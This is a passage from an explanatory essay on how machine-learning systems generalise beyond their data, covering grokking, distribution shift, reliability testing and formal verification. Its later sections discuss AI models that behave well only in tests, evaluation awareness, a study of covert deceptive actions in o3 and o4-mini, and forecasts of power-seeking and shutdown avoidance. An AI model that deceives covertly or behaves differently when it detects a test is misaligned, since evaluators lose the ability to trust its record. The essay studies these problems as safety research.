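In other experiments, the network does learn the rest of the function from its data, but only after a long delay. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the remaining cells. In their best-known run, the network learned division modulo 97 from half the table, with each number entered as a separate symbol. It fitted that half within about a thousand training steps but needed close to a million to get the other half right. Power and colleagues named this delayed success grokking. Networks trained on a smaller part of the table needed more steps to get the remaining cells right.

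By the counting argument, the known half of the table is compatible with any entries in the other half. The network fitted its data almost perfectly after both a thousand and a million training steps, but its answers in the other half were very different. This change came from the additional training, along with whatever in the network's design and settings led it to the arithmetic rule.

The missing cells were chosen at random from the same table, so they lay inside the support. A number that appeared in no training example would be much harder to predict with, because the network learns separate parameters for each symbol and never learns those of a symbol it hasn't seen. Rocha and colleagues regard this as the counterpart for symbols of a ReLU network's inability to follow a curve.

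Later studies found grokking outside arithmetic and in models other than neural networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain it by the overall size of a network's parameters. Training error is low for all sizes above a certain point, but test error is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large parameters can therefore fit its data quickly and reach the middle range much later. Liu and colleagues used this account to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) also found grokking in linear regression, and produced it on arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs.

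### Equal test scores, different behaviour outside

Networks can also learn different functions from the same data with the same training procedure, because training starts from random parameters. A number called the seed determines the random choices. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks that differed only in their seeds. The data contained only two kinds of example, input 0 with output 0 and input 1 with output 1. Every network learned both, but their outputs differed for inputs between 0 and 1.

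The sampled region in this experiment consisted of two points, and the networks saw both repeatedly. The fill distance was zero, so more samples from the region could not have made the networks agree. When Müller and colleagues added a little random noise to the training inputs, which widened the region, the networks became much more consistent. They were not necessarily more correct, since the task doesn't define a right answer for an input of 0.5.

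*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same problem in full-scale systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Underspecification means that the training data and the held-out test do not determine which of several functions the system will learn. The researchers retrained each system with a new seed or some other arbitrary change that left its held-out performance the same. The retrained versions performed differently on stress tests, which check behaviour under conditions that matter in practice. If the new conditions had only been harder, all the versions should have got worse by about the same amount.

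A follow-up from 2025, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, applies the idea to research on medical images. Christodoulou and colleagues had estimated that, in 86 per cent of papers on classifying such images, the claim to outperform earlier methods had more than a 5 per cent chance of being false. The follow-up adds the variation between seeds to their calculation. Its preliminary simulations indicate that researchers then need stronger evidence to claim that one method is better than another.

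## Does more data help when real conditions change?

Researchers have no formula for next year's flight delays, so they cannot compare a trained system's predictions with the target function. They can only test the system on examples collected under different conditions, such as in a later year or at a different hospital. These changes are usually milder than the jump from 3 to 200 in the experiments on x². Most of the new inputs resemble old ones, some are of kinds that were rare in training, and a few are of kinds that were absent from it. The correct output for the same input may also have changed.

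### Eight tasks, from 10,000 rows to millions

In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) measured the effect of more data on eight real tasks of this kind. Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet. In the flight-delay task, each row is a flight, and the columns hold features such as its route, its date and the usual weather at the airport.

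The smallest training set for each task had 10,000 rows. Rubachev and colleagues doubled it nine times, to 5.12 million, and for seven of the tasks they went further, to between 9 and 13.5 million. The two test sets for each task stayed the same throughout. One held rows from the same period as the training data. The other held later rows. For flights, the training data covered 2016 to 2022 and the later test covered 2024. (In the search-engine task, the second test set held different queries instead of later ones.)

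The table gives results under the changed conditions for one of the strongest methods, which combines several small neural networks with different settings. For the first six tasks, the score is root mean squared error, so lower is better. For the last two, it is average precision, which measures how well the method ranks delayed flights or frauds above the other flights or transactions, so higher is better. A random ranking of the bank transactions would score about 0.005, because about 0.5 per cent are frauds.

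| Task | Largest training set | Score with 10,000 rows | Score with the largest set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking time of orders | 9.0 million | 0.4862 | 0.4753 | 2% less error |
| Delivery time | 11.1 million | 0.5596 | 0.5407 | 3% less error |
| Map routing | 5.1 million | 0.1655 | 0.1574 | 5% less error |
| Weather | 13.5 million | 1.593 | 1.385 | 13% less error |
| Financial market response | 10.0 million | 0.8089 | 0.8056 | 0.4% less error |
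| Relevance of search results | 9.2 million | 0.1570 | 0.1191 | 24% less error |
| Flight delays | 10.0 million | 0.352 | 0.374 | 6% higher precision |
| Bank fraud | 11.0 million | 0.032 | 0.087 | 2.7 times the precision |

All eight scores improved, although none of the added rows came from the test conditions. The likely reason is that a flight in 2024 is much like some flight in 2019, so a system that predicts the old flights better usually predicts the new ones better too.

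But the gains were small for the amount of data. On the market task, they had largely stopped by a million rows. On the weather task, the error above a fitted minimum fell roughly as the number of rows to the power −0.18, so halving that part of the error takes about 43 times as much data. A better method could help more than extra rows. The combined networks had a lower weather error with 640,000 rows than a plain network had with 13.5 million.

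### Choosing a model for the old conditions or the new ones

Developers usually train many versions of a system with different settings and keep the one that does best on held-back validation data. They also use these data to decide when to stop training. For the results in the table, the validation rows came from conditions closer to those of the test, which for flights meant data from 2023.

Rubachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same training rows but took the validation rows from the training period. This made little difference with small training sets, but from about a million rows upwards it could reverse the effect of more data. On the weather, flight-delay and cooking-time tasks, neural networks chosen with these validation rows kept improving on rows from the old period while getting worse on later ones. LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, usually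 just gained less from the extra data or got slightly worse.

A separate experiment with 95,700 networks, ranging from about ten thousand to ten million parameters, helps to explain the reversal. On rows from the old period, larger networks did better on almost all tasks, and their advantage grew with the training set. On the changed conditions, about 100,000 parameters were enough for the best result on most tasks. As the training set grows, the network that scores best on validation data from the old period therefore differs more and more from the one that scores best on validation data from the changed conditions.

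Both procedures used the same training rows, so the extra rows alone did not cause the damage. A large training set probably lets a network learn finer details of the old period, and each such detail improves its score on validation rows from that period, even if the detail no longer holds later.

The remedy needs data from conditions like those in which people will use the system. Rubachev and colleagues had between 34,000 and 600,000 such validation rows for each task. These rows extend the coverage even though the networks never train on them. They help only if the next change resembles the last one. Flight data from 2023, for example, would be a poor guide to an airline's first weeks of a pandemic. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* recommended in 2020 that anyone who proposes a method for new conditions should also specify how to choose the model. The tabular results suggest that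 this choice matters more as datasets grow.

### Accuracy on the line

Many earlier results had suggested that models with higher accuracy under old conditions also tend to have higher accuracy under new ones. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) credit John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues with first demonstrating this pattern, now known as accuracy on the line, in 2021. When each model is plotted as a point, with its accuracy under old conditions (in-distribution) on one axis and under new conditions (out-of-distribution) on the other, the points lie close to a rising straight line for many datasets and kinds of shift.

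*Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes how to use such a line for prediction. If models that score 80 and 90 per cent under the old conditions score 60 and 72 per cent under the new ones, the line predicts 66 per cent for a model that scored 85 per cent under the old conditions, and only 84 per cent for one that was perfect. So even where the pattern holds, unlimited data from the old conditions can leave a large error under the new ones.

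Drawing the line also requires testing at least a few models against correct answers from the new conditions. Baek and colleagues found a related pattern in 2022 that partly avoids this requirement. How often two networks agree under the old conditions also predicts how often they agree under the new ones, and measuring agreement doesn't require correct answers. Still, each line describes one shift, and a different shift may have a different line. Liang and colleagues found a curve instead of a line when the mix of subgroups changes. Teney and colleagues found real datasets on which models with higher accuracy under the old conditions sometimes do worse under the new ones.

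### How wrong labels can reverse the relation

Sanyal and colleagues explain one way this reversal can happen. Suppose a classifier adds up weighted features and answers yes if the total is positive. One feature, the signal, determines the correct answer. The others, called nuisance features, have no bearing on it. The classifier can fit correct training labels using the signal alone. To fit wrong labels as well, it has to put weight on nuisance features whose values happen to distinguish the mislabelled examples.

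On new inputs from the same distribution, the contributions of the nuisance features mostly cancel. If new conditions shift many of those features at once, their contributions can add up and change the classifier's answer. More data improves the classifier's use of the signal, which raises in-distribution accuracy. But if one label in five is wrong, a larger dataset also contains more wrong labels, and fitting them makes the classifier use more nuisance features.

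Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower limit on the damage. Suppose the classifier uses k nuisance features with weights between τ and M in size. The new conditions move each of these features by an average of γ against its weight, with a random spread of σ. If the total for an input was positive but no larger than C, and C is less than kτγ, the answer changes to no with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)²/(2σ²M²)).

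With k = 100, τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, this probability is about 68 per cent. If the classifier uses 200 nuisance features instead of 100, the probability rises to 98 per cent. A shift in the opposite direction would not reduce accuracy on these inputs, but it could reduce accuracy just as much on inputs whose correct answer is no.

One simulation used 300 features, only one of which was the signal. When some labels were wrong, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. When all the labels were correct, they raised both.

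Sanyal and colleagues then trained more than 400 networks on a set of satellite photographs in which the region of the world gave a misleading clue to the label. When the labels were correct, networks that did better under the old conditions also did better under the new ones. When the researchers corrupted each label with a probability of one half, this relation reversed among networks that had fitted every training label, so those that did better under the old conditions did worse under the new ones. Among networks that had not fitted every label, for example because training had stopped early or the network was small, the relation remained positive but was weaker. Half is an extreme rate of wrong labels, although the simulation usually had only 20 per cent.

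Rubachev and colleagues compare their own reversals with these, but the cause may be different. They stopped training their networks when the validation score no longer improved, and early stopping of this kind prevented the reversal in the satellite experiment. Some patterns may have been true of the training period and false later. For example, an airport whose flights were often late in 2019 may have opened a new runway by 2024, and correcting every label in the old data would not help with that.

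### The same data with a different learner

Models can also depart from the line in a useful direction. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) changed how the classifier learns but kept the training data the same. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the input, and it can do this fairly well by using a shortcut. In a well-known set of celebrity photographs, for instance, very few of the blond people are men, so a classifier can use a person's apparent gender to predict their hair colour.

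A generative classifier instead estimates how probable the whole input is given each label, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. Because it has to account for everything in the photograph, it has to keep learning after it finds the shortcut.

On the celebrity photographs, the generative classifier correctly classified 91.2 per cent of people overall, compared with 92.4 per cent for an ordinary classifier. In the group on which each did worst, the generative classifier was right 69.4 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 50.5 per cent. On microscope images of cells, both kinds were trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from a fourth, where the generative classifier scored 90.8 per cent and the ordinary one 78.3 per cent. The extra accuracy did not come from extra data, but Li and colleagues also used a different network design for the generative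 image classifiers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the generative approach.

They chose every model by its in-distribution validation accuracy because they think it unrealistic to know in advance exactly how conditions will change. That is a fair objection to the tabular study's remedy. Without examples from the new conditions, one has to rely on the learner's inductive bias and cannot check whether it suits the coming change.

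### Volume against coverage

According to Li and colleagues, the main earlier way of overcoming shortcuts was to make the training data so diverse that everything becomes in-distribution. Their example is the 2021 model by Radford and colleagues, which learned from pictures paired with text. Such datasets usually grow in both volume and coverage, so it is hard to tell which of the two helped.

In a further experiment, Rubachev and colleagues limited the training data to a shorter period, then added more rows from within that period. For the weather task, they kept only the latest tenth of the training rows, from late spring 2023, and tested on July. They point out that more rows from spring do not restore the missing seasons. For flights, they kept March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and again tested on 2024. For cooking times, they kept the earliest quarter of the rows.

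They also supplied between 5,000 and 40,000 rows from conditions closer to the test, and compared two ways of using them. An ordinary network used them only to choose its settings and when to stop training. The other system, TabPFN v3.5, is a tabular foundation model, a network already trained on many other tables. It reads the rows of a new task as part of its input and makes predictions without changing its parameters, so the extra rows went into its input alongside the other training rows.

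With few old rows, the extra rows greatly improved TabPFN's predictions, and 40,000 of them helped more than 5,000. But as more old rows were added, TabPFN's error under the later conditions began to rise on all three tasks. One possible reason is dilution, since 40,000 relevant rows make up 80 per cent of the input when there are 10,000 old rows, but only 6 per cent when there are 640,000. The ordinary network was generally more stable and even improved as old rows were added, and the number of validation rows hardly affected its predictions.

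Extra rows sometimes increased error even without the cut in coverage. On the full cooking-time task, the error of Kumo Large, another tabular foundation model, fell from 0.4850 with 10,000 rows to 0.4825 with 80,000, then rose to 0.4852 with 640,000. TabPFN improved throughout on the same task, so the harm depended on the model as well as the data.

Comparing language models trained on old and modern text gives some idea of the effect of coverage. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a second model with the same design and amount of computation on modern web text. The two were about equally good at basic language understanding and numeracy. The model trained on old text did worse on knowledge questions, but leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved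 its overall deficit.

Levine and colleagues also measured how much descriptions of historical events surprised the model. The surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also tested whether models trained on the old text could write short programs in Python, a language that appeared only decades later. The models were given a few examples and 100 attempts at each problem. They did far worse than models trained on the web, which contains a great deal of code, but improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, a model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

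Greater scale without modern text helped a little with a modern skill, but much less than text that contains the skill did. The comparison is imperfect because scanning errors make the old books much harder to learn from and some later text got into the collection. The model has learned, for example, about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany. A stricter test would be whether such a model can arrive at later inventions. Levine and colleagues suggest the helicopter and Alan Turing's theory of computing machines as possible cases.

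### Does more data only widen the zone of interpolation?

A common view of these results is that neural networks can't extrapolate at all, and that more data only widens the region in which they interpolate. If so, no amount of data will let a present-day network solve a problem that requires extrapolation.

Networks sometimes give correct answers outside the region their training data covers, whether that region is defined as the convex hull of the data or the support of the training distribution. Balestriero and colleagues found that almost every new image lies outside the convex hull, yet networks classify ordinary photographs well. Many failures do occur outside the support of the training distribution, but recurrent networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols gave correct answers on strings of up to 500.

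A network can learn from many different problems how patterns usually continue. Someone who has seen a thousand sine waves can recognise another from a short stretch and continue it. The rest of the new wave is outside the data for that wave, but waves as a kind are well inside the data from which the person learned. This is a better defence of neural networks than the one sometimes given, that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. That theorem applies to functions on a bounded region, and it doesn't establish which function training will find or how that function behaves outside the region.

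Tasks designed to be new test the view more directly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them, but the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026.

A much higher score would not by itself refute the view, because wider training coverage could produce it. The format of the games is public, so developers can train their models on many similar games, which makes the test games more familiar. Measuring this effect would require comparing two models that are identical except that one was trained without any such games.

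The games also supply data. Each move shows the player what that move does, so a system can sample the new region for itself, much as an experimenter might hang 15 kilograms on the spring and see what happens. The system needs a general method for using this data, such as trying one action at a time and remembering the result. It has to get that method from training, but the method can work in a game that resembles no earlier one.

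Even a perfect score would not make anyone certain about the next game. The test games all come from one group of designers, and another group might build games that defeat the same methods. Two systems could also behave identically in every test game and differently in the next one, just as the two springs have the same length up to 10 kilograms. And a game usually lets the player learn from mistakes, which is no help when the first answer has to be right.

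## What can testing a trained system show about untested conditions?

When a system's first answer has to be right, its developers need to know how it behaves before anyone relies on it, and they usually find out by testing. In testing, the unknown function is the learned function itself, and the samples are the system's answers to the test inputs.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each input with the same unknown probability p, and it passes all of n independent tests. The probability of this result is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were 3/n or more, that probability would be at most e^(−3), or just under 5 per cent. So either p is below 3/n, or the tests produced a result that had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Statisticians call 3/n a 95 per cent upper bound on p, and they call this shortcut the rule of three. The 99 per cent bound is about 4.6/n.

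After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003. If people use the system ten million times a day, that bound allows anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures a day. Reducing the upper limit to one failure a day takes 30 million tests without a failure.

The rule is the PAC bound for a finite class with only one candidate and δ at 0.05, so it also covers only inputs from the distribution that supplied the tests. Suppose 1 per cent of the daily uses are of a kind that the testers never tried, and the rest resemble the tests. The system might fail on all the untried uses, which raises the bound to about 103,000 failures a day, and more tests of the old kind cannot bring it below 100,000.

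The tests must also be independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one question may provide little more information than a few of them would.

### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Engineers met these limits long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, one copy fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for a single failure, which would be weak evidence of the failure rate. Reliably distinguishing this program from one that fails ten times as often would take 342 years with the same 10,000 copies.

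Such a strict requirement can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the usual limit for civil aircraft, one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even if a system met that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and that system is only one of many on board.

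Programmers normally repair a program each time a test exposes a fault. Butler and Finelli tried to predict a program's later reliability from the record of these repairs, using data on six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of this probability and extended it, and the line reaches the required level after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

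Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so those that remain tend to cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so a long run without failures is convincing only if it comes after the last repair. Retraining a network after a failed test raises the same difficulty, because it produces a new learned function.

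Another approach is to have several teams write the program separately and combine the versions' outputs by majority vote. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two of them fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. Networks trained on the same data can also fail together because they all lack the same kinds of examples.

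Testing also cannot easily establish that the versions are independent. If two of the three failed together once in 10 million hours, that would be more than three times as often as independence predicts, yet observing even one such failure would take over 1,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also work out what a clean run should lead someone to expect. Let λ be the number of failures per hour, and suppose the observer starts with no preference among its possible values. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t₀·e^(−λt₀). The system survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt), and averaging this over the possible values of λ gives

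t₀/(t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. Similarly, a program that has passed 10,000 tests without failing has about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through ten million uses without a failure.

An observer who starts with strong confidence in the program gets a better figure, but most of the improvement comes from that initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing. A good record on earlier projects isn't enough to justify that belief. If a team has succeeded on all of its last five projects and we knew nothing about it before that, the same kind of reasoning gives its next project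 a 6/7 probability of success.

They advised designing plants and vehicles so that nobody's safety depends on software achieving such a low failure rate. British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, allowed designers to assume at best one failure per 10,000 demands on safety-critical software. By the rule of three, about 30,000 tests without a failure would support that figure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that a later safety standard, IEC 61508, strongly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding applications but notes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

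Testers can run more tests on language models than on aircraft, because they can run thousands of identical copies at once and no test has to last as long as a ten-hour flight. A large developer can run thirty million test prompts. Somebody still has to decide whether each answer is acceptable, as Butler and Finelli also point out, but for language models the number of tests is a less serious obstacle than the difference between tests and use.

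Mechanical engineers often deal with the difference between test conditions and use by overloading a part. A beam that holds twice its working load will very probably hold the working load too. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this argument rarely works for software, because software failures come from specific, unobvious combinations of events, and there is usually no single quantity like load that a tester could raise to cover the milder cases. The same program can also be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and in 1993 nobody knew how to measure the difference between two sites well enough to calculate a program's reliability at one from its reliability at the other.

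### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A test with no failures contains more information than the rule of three uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that yields a harmless answer on the first attempt may yield a harmful one on the thousandth. The paper defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. Two prompts that both look safe in a single trial can have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion.

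"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" reports that the largest elicitation probability in a collection of prompts, meaning the highest probability that any one of them produces a given behaviour, grows regularly with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Then −log Q(n) approximately follows a power law in n, so it shrinks by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in n. The paper fits this law to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and extends it to larger n.

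For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in ten thousand. Looking at prompts ten times rarer multiplies the number of zeros in the odds by two thirds, from six to four. If the next two tenfold steps do the same, the number falls to about 1.8, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

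Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72 per cent were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, not just the riskiest.

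Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off, using multiple-choice questions and 100,000 sets of background instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.05. They acknowledge that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does in a longer task.

These results improve on counting failures. They let a tester anticipate behaviour that has not yet occurred, and they show that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. But the forecast extrapolates only to more prompts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not study cases where the two differ. They point out that attackers adapt to a model's weaknesses and that users put models to new uses as they discover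 what the models can do.

Testers can search for inputs that cause failures. A single failure refutes the claim that the system never fails. A search that finds none is much less informative, because it may have covered the wrong kinds of input or stopped too early.

### Good behaviour in tests and elsewhere

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. Its difficulty can be described as a function-fitting problem. Someone observing a finished system is like the experimenter who could not tell the two springs apart. They have only a finite set of the system's answers, which could have come from a process that does what the developers want everywhere or from one that does so only in the tests.

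On this argument, even a very long record of helpful behaviour in a closed environment does not establish that an AI system will behave well after release. For instance, someone who had only had ordinary conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3 would not have expected its odd reactions to prompts containing the name "petertodd".

The philosopher Marcus Arvan reaches a more sweeping conclusion in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article from January 2025 that summarises his paper in the journal *AI & Society*. He compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both fit everything the model could have done before that date. (The date has since passed, but a later one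 would serve just as well, as in Goodman's riddle about emeralds.)

Arvan adds that no safety test has ever put a model in actual control of humanity, so testers can only simulate the situation that matters most. He thinks research into a model's internal workings has the same problem, because it too examines only a small sample of possible circumstances. He concludes that developers can never reliably establish that a model is aligned, and that society will have to rely on the same policing, incentives and deterrence it uses for people.

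An obvious objection is that the argument would undermine every prediction. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* illustrates this with gravity. All our observations are consistent with gravity stopping next year or in any later year, but we dismiss these theories because the simplest explanation is that gravity doesn't stop. According to the post, relying on the simplest explanation may be safe in practice for laws of nature, but it isn't safe for language models.

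There is good reason to treat a trained model differently from gravity. Gravity existed before anyone tested it, whereas developers adjust a model until it does well on their tests. If the training examples and tests don't distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only on the tests, this process favours both equally. Simplicity may still favour one of them, but the gravity example doesn't show which is simpler for a network to learn.

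Infinitely many rules fit the training data, but it doesn't follow that nobody can tell which one the model has learned, because counting rules doesn't tell us how likely each one is. Training sets a network's parameters, and many different settings can compute the same function, so some functions are far more likely to result than others. A rule with an arbitrary date in it might be very improbable for this reason. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* observes that almost no possible programs write fluent English or produce realistic pictures, yet training found GPT-4 and the image generator Midjourney. The existence of countless bad alternatives therefore can't by itself prevent training from finding a system that reliably serves its users.

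This reply succeeds against the claim that alignment is impossible. It is weaker against the claim that testing cannot confirm alignment, because people recognise fluent English and realistic pictures by looking at the kind of outputs that training aimed for, whereas in Arvan's example nobody has seen the outputs.

### How far clean tests can raise confidence

Some people who accept the function-fitting argument also hold that good behaviour in tests need not even make good behaviour elsewhere more likely. They can cite Newton's mechanics, which passed its tests for two centuries but fails for objects moving close to the speed of light. A small calculation shows when the claim is right.

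Suppose there are only three possibilities. The system behaves well everywhere, with a prior probability of 0.5. It behaves well in the tests and badly outside them, with a probability of 0.1. Or it behaves badly everywhere, including on 5 per cent of test inputs, with a probability of 0.4. A system of the third kind passes n independent tests with probability 0.95^n, while the other two always pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is good everywhere after n clean tests is

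0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.95^n).

| Clean tests | Good everywhere | Bad only outside the tests | Bad everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.596 | 0.119 | 0.285 |
| 30 | 0.729 | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.830 | 0.166 | 0.004 |
| unlimited | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.000 |

Clean tests raise the probability of good behaviour outside the tested conditions from 0.5 to more than 0.8, so the stronger claim is false in this case. They do this by ruling out systems that would misbehave both in the tests and outside them. After about a hundred tests, almost no such systems are left to rule out, and more tests cannot raise the probability above five sixths. The odds that the system behaves well everywhere, rather than misbehaving only outside the tests, stay at five to one. The probability that it misbehaves only outside the tests therefore also rises, from 0.1 to 0.167, as the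 other systems are ruled out.

The ceiling depends only on the prior probabilities. It would be 0.98 if the second possibility had started at 0.01 and the third at 0.49, but 0.56 if they had started at 0.4 and 0.1. Confidence approaches the ceiling faster when the third kind of system fails more often. If it failed on one test in a million instead of one in twenty, 10,000 clean tests would raise the probability of good behaviour everywhere only from 0.5 to 0.502.

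The stronger claim can be true under different assumptions. Suppose the systems that fail 5 per cent of the tests behave perfectly in real use, perhaps because only the artificial wording of the tests confuses them. The probability of good behaviour in untested conditions then starts at 0.9, and clean tests lower it to 0.83. Under Wolpert's equal weighting of all functions, clean tests would leave the probability unchanged. So clean tests are evidence of good behaviour in untested conditions only if systems that fail there also tend to fail the tests. That is plausible for many ordinary faults, such as poor arithmetic, but much less plausible for a system that behaves well because it is being watched.

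### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell that it is being tested. Without this ability, a system could behave well in tests and badly in real use only if the test inputs happened to differ from real ones, for example because the testers forgot a topic. A system that has it can use the fact of being tested like any other feature of its input, so tests and real use lie in different regions however closely the testers copy the topics and wording of real requests.

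This gives a reason to raise the prior probability of the second possibility. If it is 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the third falls to 0.2, the ceiling drops from 0.83 to 0.625. The bound from the rule of three also becomes weaker. Suppose a system recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Of 10,000 tests, only the 1,000 it fails to recognise provide information about its behaviour when it does not detect a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in that condition is 0.003, or 30,000 failures a day at ten million daily uses, and this applies to real use only if the unrecognised tests resemble it in other respects. If the system recognises every test, the rule gives no bound for that condition.

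In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider a written set of principles against deception before acting. They measured how often the models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information. The rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

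But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested. Further experiments indicated that this belief made covert actions less frequent, and that its absence made them more frequent. OpenAI and Apollo therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. They would have missed the evidence for this if they had only counted tests without covert actions and not read the models' reasoning, although a model could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

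The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls the wider problem an evaluation gap. It concludes that a system's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. It also reports that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after release.

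Developers can narrow the gap between tested and untested conditions by sampling from real use. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past users' requests, running small trial releases, and tracking the highest elicitation probabilities once a system is in service. Their forecasting method could then help developers predict a rare failure, if future requests resemble recent ones. But a system released to a few thousand people has few opportunities to do things that would require far more users or power.

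## What can give assurance beyond the sampled region?

A test shows a network's answer to one input, but developers can sometimes use the network's parameters to prove a claim about its answers to every input in a region, including inputs that neither training nor testing covered. Computer scientists call this formal verification.

### Bounding a network's outputs

Take a network with one input and two ReLU units,

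f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3),

and suppose we want limits on its output for every x from 0 to 10. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network step by step. The first unit receives x − 1, which lies between −1 and 9, so it outputs something between 0 and 9. The second receives x − 3, which lies between −3 and 7, so it outputs something between 0 and 7. Doubling the first range gives 0 to 18, and subtracting the second gives −7 to 18.

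The true range is 0 to 11, because the function is zero up to x = 1, rises to 4 at x = 3 and then follows x + 1. The interval method overestimates this range because it allows the first unit to output 9 while the second outputs 0. The first unit outputs 9 only at x = 10, where the second outputs 7. Still, no output can lie outside the calculated limits. These limits are enough to prove that the output stays below 20 throughout the region, even if all the training inputs lay between 0 and 2, but not to determine whether it stays below 15.

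*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes tighter methods that track how each unit depends on the input. One of them, CROWN, encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines. In the example, the first unit is at most 0.9x and the second is at least x − 3, so the output is at most 1.8x − (x − 3) = 0.8x + 3, which reaches 11 at x = 10. The first unit is also at least 0.35(x − 1) and the second at most 0.7x, so the output is at least −0.7. A verifier can close the remaining gap by splitting the region at x = 3. Below 3, the second unit is off and the output lies between 0 and 4, while above 3, both units are on and the output is exactly x + 1.

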